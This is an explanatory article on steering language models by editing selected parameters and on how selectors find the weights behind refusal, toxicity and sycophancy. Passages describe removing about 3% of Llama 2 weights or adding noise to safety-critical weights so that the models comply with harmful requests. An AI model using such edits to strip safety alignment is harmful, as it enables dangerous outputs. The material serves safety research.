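# Steering language models by editing selected parameters, and testing causal claims about those parameters

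## What does it mean to steer a model by editing some of its parameters?

Parameter editing changes how a language model behaves by altering some of its weights and leaving the rest unchanged. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training. There are often billions of them, arranged in matrices, and they are the same for every text. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each text. Changing a weight therefore affects every later run of the model, whereas changing an activation affects only one run.

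An edit can change any *parameter subset*, such as single weights, rows or columns of a matrix, attention heads or whole layers. An edit's *mask* lists the weights it is allowed to change, and a *selector* is any procedure that chooses those weights by scoring how important each weight is to a behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers that is 768 long in the small version of GPT-2 and runs to thousands in larger models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream and described it as a plain sum: the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has two blocks, attention and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron,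 also called a feed-forward network). Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

These formulas leave out a rescaling step before each block. Because the blocks only add to the stream, a contribution stays there unless a later block adds its negative. Researchers can therefore consider one component's contribution by itself. An edit to one component still affects every later layer, since each takes the altered sum as its input. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product e · x of the token's stored vector e and the final vector x. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

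Attention blocks carry information from one position in the text to another. Each block contains several parallel heads. A head computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one, then forms a weighted sum of short vectors (often 64 or 128 numbers long) derived from those positions. It multiplies the result by its *output projection*, a matrix that maps the short vector to the full width of the stream. Model files usually store the output projections of all the heads in a layer side by side in one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that multiplying the heads' concatenated vectors by this matrix gives exactly the sum of the heads' separate contributions. Each head's output projection is therefore a block of columns that an editor can change without changing the other heads' projections.

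The MLP block treats each position separately and has two main matrices. The first has one row k for each of the block's n neurons, and the second has one column v for each. The dot product of a neuron's row with the stream vector, passed through a non-linear function f, gives the neuron's activation m. That activation then multiplies the neuron's column, which is known as its *value vector*. The output of the whole block is a weighted sum of value vectors:

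MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared this arrangement to a memory, in which the row is a key that matches certain inputs and the value vector is what the block adds when the match is good. Many recent models have a third, gating matrix, which changes the formula for m but leaves the weighted sum intact (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). The orientation of the matrices also varies between papers, which matters when comparing them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) puts the value vectors in rows because it multiplies from the other side.

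A value vector has a fixed relation to the vocabulary. If one ignores the later layers, adding mᵢvᵢ to the stream changes a token's score by mᵢ(e · vᵢ), where mᵢ depends on the text but e · vᵢ depends only on the weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used this to list the thirty tokens that each of 120 value vectors in GPT-2 promotes most. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Graduate students could match 37% of the listed tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. Value vectors are therefore not arbitrary, though most of the tokens fitted no concept the students could name. Zhang and colleagues add that a single neuron may be active for several unrelated concepts, so editing it to change one can disturb the others.

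### What one altered column does

Take a block with two neurons and a stream only two numbers wide. Let the second matrix be

```
V = | 2  1 |
    | 1  3 |
```

so that the value vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose that the second number in the output raises the scores of insulting words. One editor changes the second column from (1, 3) to (1, 0). Another sets the whole second row to zero.

| Activations (m₁, m₂) | Original output | After the column edit | After the row edit |
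|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (5, 5) | (5, 2) | (5, 0) |

The column edit shifts the output by m₂ × (0, −3), so it has no effect on texts where the second neuron is inactive and a larger effect the more active that neuron is. The row edit removes one output coordinate, regardless of which neurons contributed to it. In real models, the distinction between texts the column edit affects and texts it doesn't is less clear, because the smooth activation functions now in common use seldom produce exactly zero.

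*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of the same idea. It adds λukᵀ to a weight matrix, where u and k are vectors and λ is a number. This shifts the output for an input h by λu(k · h). The vector u sets the direction of the shift, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its strength. In the column edit above, u and k are both (0, 1) and λ is −3. *Steer2Edit* applies such changes to the output projections of individual heads and the columns of individual MLP neurons.

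Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by raising the weights of only ten value vectors in the sum. They changed the sum itself, but multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its column by that constant, so an editor could make this kind of change permanent by scaling columns.

### Four ways to change a model's behaviour

The easiest way to steer a model is to change its input. In prompting, a developer places instructions or examples before the user's text without changing the model. The effect lasts only while the added text is there, and the model has to process that text again with each request unless the serving software can reuse earlier work. In an experiment in *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), adding written notes from past tasks to an agent's prompt raised the time for reading the prompt from 63 to 280 milliseconds.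 Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare methods for adapting models in *From Weights to Activations*. They list flexibility as one of prompting's strengths, and sensitivity to wording and to the order of examples among its weaknesses.

Full fine-tuning goes to the other extreme. It continues the model's training on new examples and lets every weight move. The work comes before deployment, and the finished model runs as fast as the old one, but each variant is a complete new set of weights. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, that meant 350 gigabytes per variant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, reduced this burden with low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, whose product is added to it:

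W′ = W + BA

The shared inner dimension of B and A, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. A square matrix in GPT-3 can be 12,288 numbers wide, with about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 entries together. Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Once BA is added to W, the model takes no extra time to run. LoRA trains few numbers, but the merged product generally changes every entry of the matrices it is applied to, so the edit is not confined to a small subset of parameters.

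LoRA can perform as well as full fine-tuning on a task while changing the model's weights quite differently. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that the two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized training sets, and in reinforcement learning even with LoRA at rank 1. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded what its thin matrices could hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure.

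Activation steering leaves the weights as they are and changes the activations during each run. In the simplest version, which Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use as a baseline, the program adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the *steering vector*, usually the difference between the average activations with and without a behaviour, and α is the strength. This method adds the same αv to every token's activations, whether or not they need correcting. Herbster and colleagues also tried variants that correct only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a threshold, and these did less damage to the model's general abilities.

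Adding the vector takes almost no time, but the software around it may slow the model down. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) measured a rise from 127 to 159 milliseconds per call, about 25%, in a model that controls robots, and traced it to the fixed delay from interrupting the program at the chosen layer. Better engineering removes much of this kind of overhead. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, built steering into vLLM, a program for serving language models, and ran 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than earlier steering software. Steering also takes longer when the vector isn't ready in advance. The steered agent in *Neural Procedural Memory* took 71 milliseconds to read its prompt, but finding a suitable vector and strength took another 208. With the search for relevant notes, the total was 293 milliseconds, compared with 294 for the agent with the written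 notes.

Editing a parameter subset changes a model's weights, as fine-tuning does, but only the weights selected by a mask. Some methods train these weights, and others calculate their new values directly. Both finish before the model is put into use, and the edited model runs like any other, with no steering code or extra computation. A weight edit is less flexible than a steering vector, which an operator can turn up for one request and off for the next. The edit applies to every request until someone restores the old values.

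| Method | What changes | When | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | At each request | Processing the added tokens |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Before use | None added, but a full copy of the model per variant |
| LoRA | Chosen matrices, through a low-rank addition | Before use | None added once merged |
| Activation steering | Activations at chosen layers | During each run | From negligible to about a quarter more time, depending on the software |
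| Editing a parameter subset | Only the weights in the mask | Before use | None added |

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) places prompts, activation vectors and weights on a continuum from volatile to rigid. A steering intervention can be moved toward the rigid end by writing it into the weights.

### The behaviours, and perplexity

Most of the edits discussed here concern a few behaviours. *Refusal* is declining a user's request, which developers want when the user asks for help with a crime or a weapon. *Over-refusal* is refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer program. An edit that makes a model refuse everything scores perfectly on dangerous requests, so the refusal and over-refusal rates mean little separately. *Toxicity* is abusive, hateful or threatening language, which researchers commonly measure with an automatic classifier.

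*Truthfulness* is the tendency to say what is true and avoid repeating common misconceptions. It differs from honesty, which concerns whether a model's statements match the information it has. Herbster and colleagues tested honesty by telling a model that it had made a specific mistake in earlier work, such as missing a security flaw, and then having a user ask about that work. They counted a reply as dishonest if it left out the mistake. *Sycophancy* is fitting an answer to the user's apparent opinions or wishes at the expense of accuracy, as when a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *Social bias* is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a model describes or treats people of different genders, ethnicities, religions or other groups. Scores for all of these depend on the prompts used and how the replies are scored, and none of them measures a single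 quantity inside the model.

Editors also need to know whether the model can still write, and the usual quick check is *perplexity*. For each token of a text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of −ln p over the text is the cross-entropy H, and

perplexity = e^H

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity on ordinary text after an edit suggests that the edit damaged the model. Researchers can also use the unsteered model to score text that the steered model wrote, as Herbster and colleagues did with cross-entropy. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality, since highly repetitive text is easy to predict.

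### Three claims about an edit

Suppose a selector picks 1% of a model's MLP columns, an editor rescales them, and the model then refuses 90% of dangerous requests, up from 60%. The simplest claim is that the edit changes the model's behaviour. Comparing the model before and after the edit can establish this, given enough prompts and a sound scoring method.

The claim that the choice of parameters mattered needs further evidence, because rescaling any 1% of the columns might have raised refusals as much. Testing it requires making the same kind of edit to other subsets of equal size and comparing the effects on refusals.

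The strongest claim is that the behaviour was located in the edited columns before the edit. This can be false even when the edit works and the choice of columns matters. In the two-number stream, suppose an attention head adds (0, 3) on insulting texts, and an MLP column active on the same texts adds (1, 0). Changing that column to (1, −3) cancels the insult, even though the insult came from the head. The choice of column still mattered, because the same change to a column inactive on those texts would have had no effect.

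Removing a component is also an unreliable way to test where a behaviour is located. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that setting weights or activations to zero can push a model into states unlike those it normally enters. A behaviour may then fail because of the general disruption, whatever the component's normal role. A behaviour can also return without the old weights being restored. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering that suppressed refusal or shortened answers into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them. Where fine-tuning brought the original behaviour back, it reversed on average only 0.4% of the change to the weights.

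## How are the parameters behind a behaviour found?

Selection methods base their scores on different kinds of evidence. Some only summarise numbers already present in the model. Others use gradients to estimate the effect of changing a component. Only a few measure that effect, by changing the component and running the model again.

### Scores from weights and activations

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, |Wᵢⱼ|, where i numbers the outputs of a matrix and j its inputs. This score comes from pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its least important weights to zero. Magnitude is calculated without sample text, so it gives the same ranking for every behaviour, whether refusal or French grammar.

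Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, showed with a two-input neuron, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, how magnitude can pick the wrong weight. If w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1, magnitude pruning removes w₁. But if x₁ is usually about 50 and x₂ about 1, the two weights contribute 5 and 1 to the output, and removing w₁ does more damage. Such inputs do occur, since a few activations in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest. Their score, Wanda, therefore multiplies each weight by the size of its input:

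Wanda score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all tokens of some sample text. Wanda compares weights only within the same row of a weight matrix. When Sun, Liu and colleagues zeroed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning.

Because Wanda uses sample text, a researcher can target a behaviour by choosing the text. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran Wanda on harmful requests followed by refusals and used only the activations from the refusals.

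*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of both scores for whole rows, because its edits zero one row at a time. Magnitude becomes the average of |Wᵢⱼ| along the row, and Wanda becomes the sum along the row of |Wᵢⱼ| times the root mean square of input j. The paper also tests mean activation, the average of |hᵢ| over the sample tokens, where hᵢ is the row's output. This score is a weak guide to any one behaviour, because a row that is highly active on dangerous requests may be highly active on everything.

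### Weight times gradient

Wei and colleagues scored each weight by estimating how much a loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The loss was −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a suitable refusal. The gradient g of the loss with respect to a weight w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −wg. The score, taken from a pruning method called SNIP, is the size of this estimate, |wg|. They took the absolute value for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different examples don't cancel.

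The estimate treats the loss as a straight line. Adding the curvature h, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, gives a better one:

change in loss ≈ −wg + w²h/2

Consider two weights.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value w | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient g | 0.1 | 1 |
| Curvature h | 1 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 2 | 0.5 |
| First-order score, the size of wg | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Change in loss when zeroed | −0.2 + 2 = +1.8 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |

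Magnitude ranks A first, and the first-order score ranks B first. Magnitude gives the correct order here, since zeroing A changes the loss more. The first-order estimate for A even has the wrong sign. But magnitude is correct only by chance, because if A's curvature were zero, removing A would change the loss by −0.2, and B would be the more important weight.

The signs also matter, because removing A makes refusals less likely while removing B makes them more likely. A score that drops the sign can identify weights with a large influence on refusal, but it doesn't show whether they promote or oppose it. The formula also covers only one weight at a time. Zeroing two weights together adds an interaction term, which can be large if each weight can compensate for the loss of the other.

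Wanda corresponds to the curvature term for a more local loss, the squared change in one neuron's output summed over the sample tokens. At the original weights, this loss and its gradient are both zero. The curvature for input j is 2‖Xⱼ‖², so the curvature term w²h/2 is the square of the Wanda score. Sun, Liu and colleagues therefore call Wanda a renaissance of Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 pruning method that used the curvature of the whole network's loss.

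### When the gradient is close to zero

A component can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Take f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2. The function is flat there, so input times gradient gives 0, although removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x₀ to the actual input:

score = (x − x₀) × average gradient between x₀ and x

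With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With several inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual inputs and the output at the baseline. Eswar and colleagues approximated the average gradient with 16 points along the line, which takes about 16 times as much gradient computation as a single-point score.

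*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score that a researcher wants to explain and passes it backwards through the network. At each linear layer, every output's relevance Rᵢ goes to the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (Wᵢⱼxⱼ / Σₖ Wᵢₖxₖ) · Rᵢ

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to an output with a relevance of 3, they receive 2 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel, which makes the shares very large. For example, 4 and −3 sum to 1, so the inputs would receive 4 and −3 times the output's relevance. Practical versions add a small term to the denominator to limit these multiples, and a variant called AttnLRP adds rules for attention. LRP needs only one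 backward pass. Like integrated gradients, it estimates importance without testing what happens when a component changes.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a label from activations. To rank attention heads for refusal, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each head's activations to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, then picked the heads whose probes were most accurate on new examples. They used this as a baseline for their weight scores. High accuracy shows that a head's activations carry information about the prompt, but not that later layers use that information to produce the output.

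Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found a case where this distinction mattered. He studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model working as an agent that could run code, search the web or ask the user for help. He re-expressed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. He then trained probes on those features to detect prompts that called for more or less of five traits, and turned each probe back into a steering vector.

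Two of the probes came from the same layer and the same autoencoder and were almost equally accurate, but their steering vectors had very different effects. The probe for risk-taking had an R² of 0.795, meaning it accounted for 79.5% of the variance in the labels of held-out prompts. The probe for eagerness to use tools had an R² of 0.792. Adding the tool-use vector made the agent take more actions of its own, with an effect size of 0.39 standard deviations. The risk vector's effect size was 0.00 at best.

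Steering along the risk direction changed the agent's behaviour, so Yap's description of the direction as "causally inert" is too strong. Steering reduced how often the agent asked the user for help by 0.51 standard deviations, and raised the share of scenarios in which the agent used no tool from 38% to 70%. At one strength, it also raised the study's own measure of risk-taking by 0.40. But the agent did not act independently in place of asking. Although the result comes from one model and 50 scenarios per condition, it is enough to show that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how steering along its direction will change behaviour.

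### Activation patching and causal tracing

To test a component's effect directly, researchers change the component and run the model again. The crudest change is to zero the component's output. Hanna and colleagues consider it less harmful to substitute the average output over a dataset, though even an average may be unlike anything the model normally computes. *Activation patching* substitutes an output that the model produced on a different prompt. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how far the answer moves toward the second prompt's answer.

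*Causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how language models recall facts, is a version of this with three runs:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation, at one layer and one token.

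The score for that layer and token is how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. A large recovery shows that restoring the activation is sufficient to bring back some of that probability in an otherwise damaged run. It doesn't show that the activation is necessary, since restoring a different one might have worked as well.

Patching and tracing intervene on activations, so they measure where information passes through the model for particular prompts. They don't identify the weights behind a behaviour, and a high tracing score doesn't show that a layer is a good place to edit. Hanna and colleagues knew of no equivalent of patching for parameters.

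Patching is also slow, because each component needs its own run. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. If z is a component's activation on the original prompt, z′ its activation on the other prompt, and M the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, then

effect of patching ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇M

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to z. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model, but it brings back the problem of gradients near zero.

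### Scoring connections with EAP-IG

A head may matter only because of what it sends to one particular later head. Since each block reads a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can treat the contribution of an earlier component u to the input of a later component v as a separate connection, or edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives that edge the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. The highest-scoring edges form a proposed *circuit*, a small part of the network that should be able to perform the task when the rest of the model is disrupted.

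*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) identified a case in which EAP breaks down completely. Researchers often want a circuit that preserves the model's whole output distribution, so they measure the divergence between the outputs before and after patching. On the original prompt, before any patching, this divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero as well, so every edge gets a score of zero. The remedy was to combine EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It replaces the single gradient with the average over m inputs that blend the original prompt's vectors s with the altered prompt's vectors s′:

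EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to m

The gradient generally isn't zero on the blended inputs. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses EAP-IG to edit a model's knowledge, gives a second reason for switching from plain EAP. A neuron that is already fully active has almost no local gradient, so plain EAP can leave out intermediate steps and produce a "broken" circuit.

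EAP-IG still only estimates the effect of patching. Researchers test the proposed circuit afterwards by disrupting everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. Anyone who wants to edit the weights must also decide which matrices correspond to the chosen edges.

| Selector | What it uses | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Weights | Description of the model |
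| Wanda | Weights and input activations | Estimate of the change in a neuron's output |
| Mean activation | Output activations | Correlation with the sample text |
| Weight times gradient | Weights and one gradient | Estimate of the effect of zeroing |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path | Estimate of the contribution to an output |
| LRP | Activations, weights and backward rules | Estimate of the contribution to an output |
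| Linear probe | Activations and labels | Correlation with the labels |
| Activation patching, causal tracing | Repeated runs with altered activations | Intervention |
| EAP-IG | Activations from two prompts and averaged gradients | Estimate of the effect of patching |

### Generative Causal Mediation for long answers

Most patching experiments measure the probability of a single next word, such as "Seattle". That doesn't work well for sycophancy or writing in verse, which show only over a whole answer. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extended patching to such behaviours. They started with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and had the model answer both. They then ran the prose prompt with one head patched from the verse prompt,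 and compared the probabilities of the two complete answers:

score of a head = ln p(verse answer) − ln p(prose answer)

Both probabilities come from the patched run. A head scores highly if patching it makes the existing verse answer more likely relative to the prose one. Because both answers are already written, no judge has to read new text for every head. They also tried attribution patching, and a *knockout* version that sets the head's output to zero instead of patching it.

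They used the rankings to choose heads for activation steering, without changing the weights. The tests covered refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, with 50 prompt pairs per task. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

| How the heads were chosen | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
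| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.26 |

Attribution patching did as well as real patching with a fraction of the computation. Knockouts did no better than chance, perhaps because a head that is necessary for distinguishing two answers can't always switch the model from one to the other. The averages probably understate the benefit of selecting heads, since they include settings that steered every head, where the ranking makes no difference.

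The advantage also depended on which steering method Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used. When they added the difference between average activations, at least one of their rankings beat the baseline in 94% of comparisons. When they used a method that learns its changes from examples, the figure was 44%. In some models and tasks, selecting heads was unnecessary, because steering all of them at once worked just as well as steering a chosen few.

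### Separating a behaviour from general ability

The weights with the largest effect on refusals include many that the model needs to write any sentence. *Contrastive scoring* is meant to filter these out. The researcher scores each component on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts of matching form, then subtracts the second score from the first. The effects of what the two sets share, such as grammar and request format, should roughly cancel.

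Eswar and colleagues used this method to find rows that push a model toward complying with harmful requests, so that zeroing them would make it refuse. They measured how strongly the model leaned toward opening words such as "Unfortunately" over openings such as "Sure", and used LRP or integrated gradients to find each row's contribution. They kept only contributions toward compliance and converted them into percentile ranks within each layer. Their final score also includes a penalty for rows that matter in ordinary text:

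score = rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts − λ × rank on ordinary text

Suppose row A has ranks of 0.95 on harmful prompts, 0.90 on harmless prompts and 0.90 on ordinary text, and row B has 0.80, 0.20 and 0.30. A ranks higher than B on harmful prompts alone, but with λ = 0.5, A scores −0.40 and B scores 0.45.

Wei and colleagues instead protected general ability with a hard cut-off. In each row of a matrix, they took the q% of weights most important for safety and discarded any that were also among the p% most important for general instructions. In Llama 2 chat models, this left about 3% of the weights. Removing those weights raised the success rate of attacks from zero to over 90%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. A penalty can keep a row on the list despite some general use if it is very important for the behaviour, whereas the cut-off excludes it regardless.

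Two reasonable selectors may still choose very different components. The usual measure of agreement is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of components in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Eswar and colleagues found an overlap of only 3–6% between the top 1% of rows chosen by LRP and by integrated gradients for refusal. Overlap here is the number of shared rows divided by the number of distinct rows across both lists, so two lists of 100 rows that share 10 have an overlap of 10/190, or about 5%. They describe their result as 3 to 6 shared rows in every 100, but the formula gives about 6 to 11. Two random lists of that size would have an overlap of about 0.5%. In their head-to-head audit of selectors, zeroing either list could still make models refuse. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that one of the selectors is wrong, though it does count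 against treating either list as the only place where refusal happens.

Overlap also depends on how many rows are selected. Two random selections of 30% of the rows would have a Jaccard overlap of about 18%, so an overlap figure means little without the selection size.

### Expected Safety Impact

The gradient scores described so far ask how a weight affects the probability of a fixed refusal. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, instead ask how it affects the safety of the answers that the model actually writes. They define S as the average probability, according to a separate judge model, that the model's answers to harmful prompts are safe. If a weight θ changes by a small amount Δθ, S changes by about Δθ times its gradient. Choosing a score then comes down to deciding how large a change to expect.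 Using the plain gradient assumes that all weights move equally far, and weight times gradient assumes that they move in proportion to their size. Qi and colleagues use a standard deviation σ:

Expected Safety Impact (ESI) = |σ(θ) · ∂S/∂θ|

They calculate σ from a single copy of the model, in which each weight has only one value, so σ must measure the spread of a group of weights, presumably those in the same matrix. If so, σ affects how weights in different matrices rank against each other, but the ranking within a matrix depends only on the gradient.

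The gradient of S can't be calculated directly, because a model writes by sampling one token after another, and a choice between separate tokens has no gradient. Qi and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax to replace each sampled token with a blend of all tokens in the vocabulary, with nearly all the weight on one of them. A matrix then maps the blend to identical tokens in the judge's vocabulary, so the gradient can pass from the judge's verdict back to the model's parameters. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, as the judge, and a different judge gave similar results.

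To test the ranking, they added random noise to the top 1% of weights and measured how often the model complied fully with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, this attack success rate rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise in the top 1% as ranked by SNIP raised it to 37.6%, and noise in a random 1% to 15.6%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the rise, because garbled text wouldn't count as full compliance. But the random weights came from the whole model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing particular weights from the effect of choosing particular layers.

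The location of the high-scoring weights depended on the kind of model. In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, many were in the middle layers, in the MLPs and especially in the attention blocks' value matrices, which produce the vectors that heads carry between positions. In mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many alternative MLPs, or experts, and uses only a few for each token, the high scores shifted to experts in the late layers. Qi and colleagues compared layers by adding up the scores of their weights, so part of the shift toward experts may arise because experts hold most of such a model's weights, but that wouldn't explain why the late layers scored highest.

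One of the two uses of the scores is Safety Enhancement Tuning, which trains only the highest-scoring 1% of weights on examples of safe answers for 100 steps. The table gives HarmBench attack success rates for models that had no prior safety training, after training on one of two safety datasets.

| Model | Before | Random 1% | LoRA | Safety Enhancement Tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
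| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 61.2% | 31.8% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1% | 46.2% | 23.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 32.7% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

Training 1% of the weights was almost as effective as training all of them, and scores in mathematics, general knowledge and programming stayed close to their original level. The tuned models may also have begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, since this dataset pairs harmful requests only with refusals, but Qi and colleagues didn't measure this.

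Safety Preserving Adaptation instead protects a model that is already safe while a developer trains it for a new task, by freezing the weights with high scores. In the experiments, it trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3 8B improved from 71.1% to 78.0% on that task, and its attack success rate rose only from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% of the weights gave nearly the same accuracy, 77.8%, but raised attack success to 26.1%. Across three models and three tasks, the method limited the increase in attack success to 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and 1.7 to 2.0 points on WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are disguised. The WildJailbreak increases are somewhat more than the 1% stated in the paper's abstract.

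All of these tasks used harmless training data. Wei and colleagues had earlier frozen the safety-critical weights of Llama 2 chat models and then fine-tuned the rest as an attacker might. Freezing helped only against small changes to the model, and Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have created new pathways around the frozen weights.

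## How can weight edits be calculated without retraining?

A formula can convert a direction in activation space into new weight values, which avoids the training step in Safety Enhancement Tuning. Model Surgery adds the same vector to thousands of rows in the model's MLPs. Steer2Edit calculates a separate change for each attention head and MLP neuron. Both methods collect activations by running the model on example texts, and neither computes gradients through the model.

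### Model Surgery

To make LLaMA2-7B less toxic, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, first trained a linear classifier (a probe) on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Its input was the model's last-layer output, averaged over each comment's tokens. The probe labelled 89.75% of new comments correctly. It has one vector for each label, and the edit uses the vector p for "toxic".

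The next step picks neurons that toxic text tends to leave inactive. Each MLP neuron in LLaMA2 has a row k in the gating matrix and is almost inactive when k · x is well below zero. Wang and colleagues compared all 352,256 gating rows with p using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. They took the 16,384 rows with the most negative values. These rows hold 67 million weights, about 1% of the model. To each row they added a multiple of the probe:

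k′ = k + αp

The edit changes the neuron's gate input from k · x to k · x + α(p · x), with α = 1.08 for toxicity, so the input rises most on texts whose activations point along p. Suppose k = (−1, 2), p = (1, 0) and α = 1, so k′ = (0, 2). On a toxic text with x = (2, 0.5), the gate input goes from −1 to 1 and the neuron switches on. On an arithmetic problem with x = (0, 1), the gate input stays at 2. Wang and colleagues found that the probe was nearly perpendicular to the model's average activations on tasks such as school mathematics, which would explain why the edit did little damage there.

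The method assumes that neurons that are inactive on toxic text push the output away from toxicity when they activate. It selects them by their gating rows and ignores their value vectors. The edited model's activations did move toward the non-toxic side of the probe. The reverse approach, subtracting p from the rows most aligned with it, worked much less well.

| LLaMA2-7B | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Mean of four ability tests | Perplexity |
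|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Model Surgery | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |
| Same vector, random rows | 15.0 | 74.5 | 34.7 | 6.43 |
| Random vector, selected rows | 41.2 | 76.9 | 35.1 | 6.29 |

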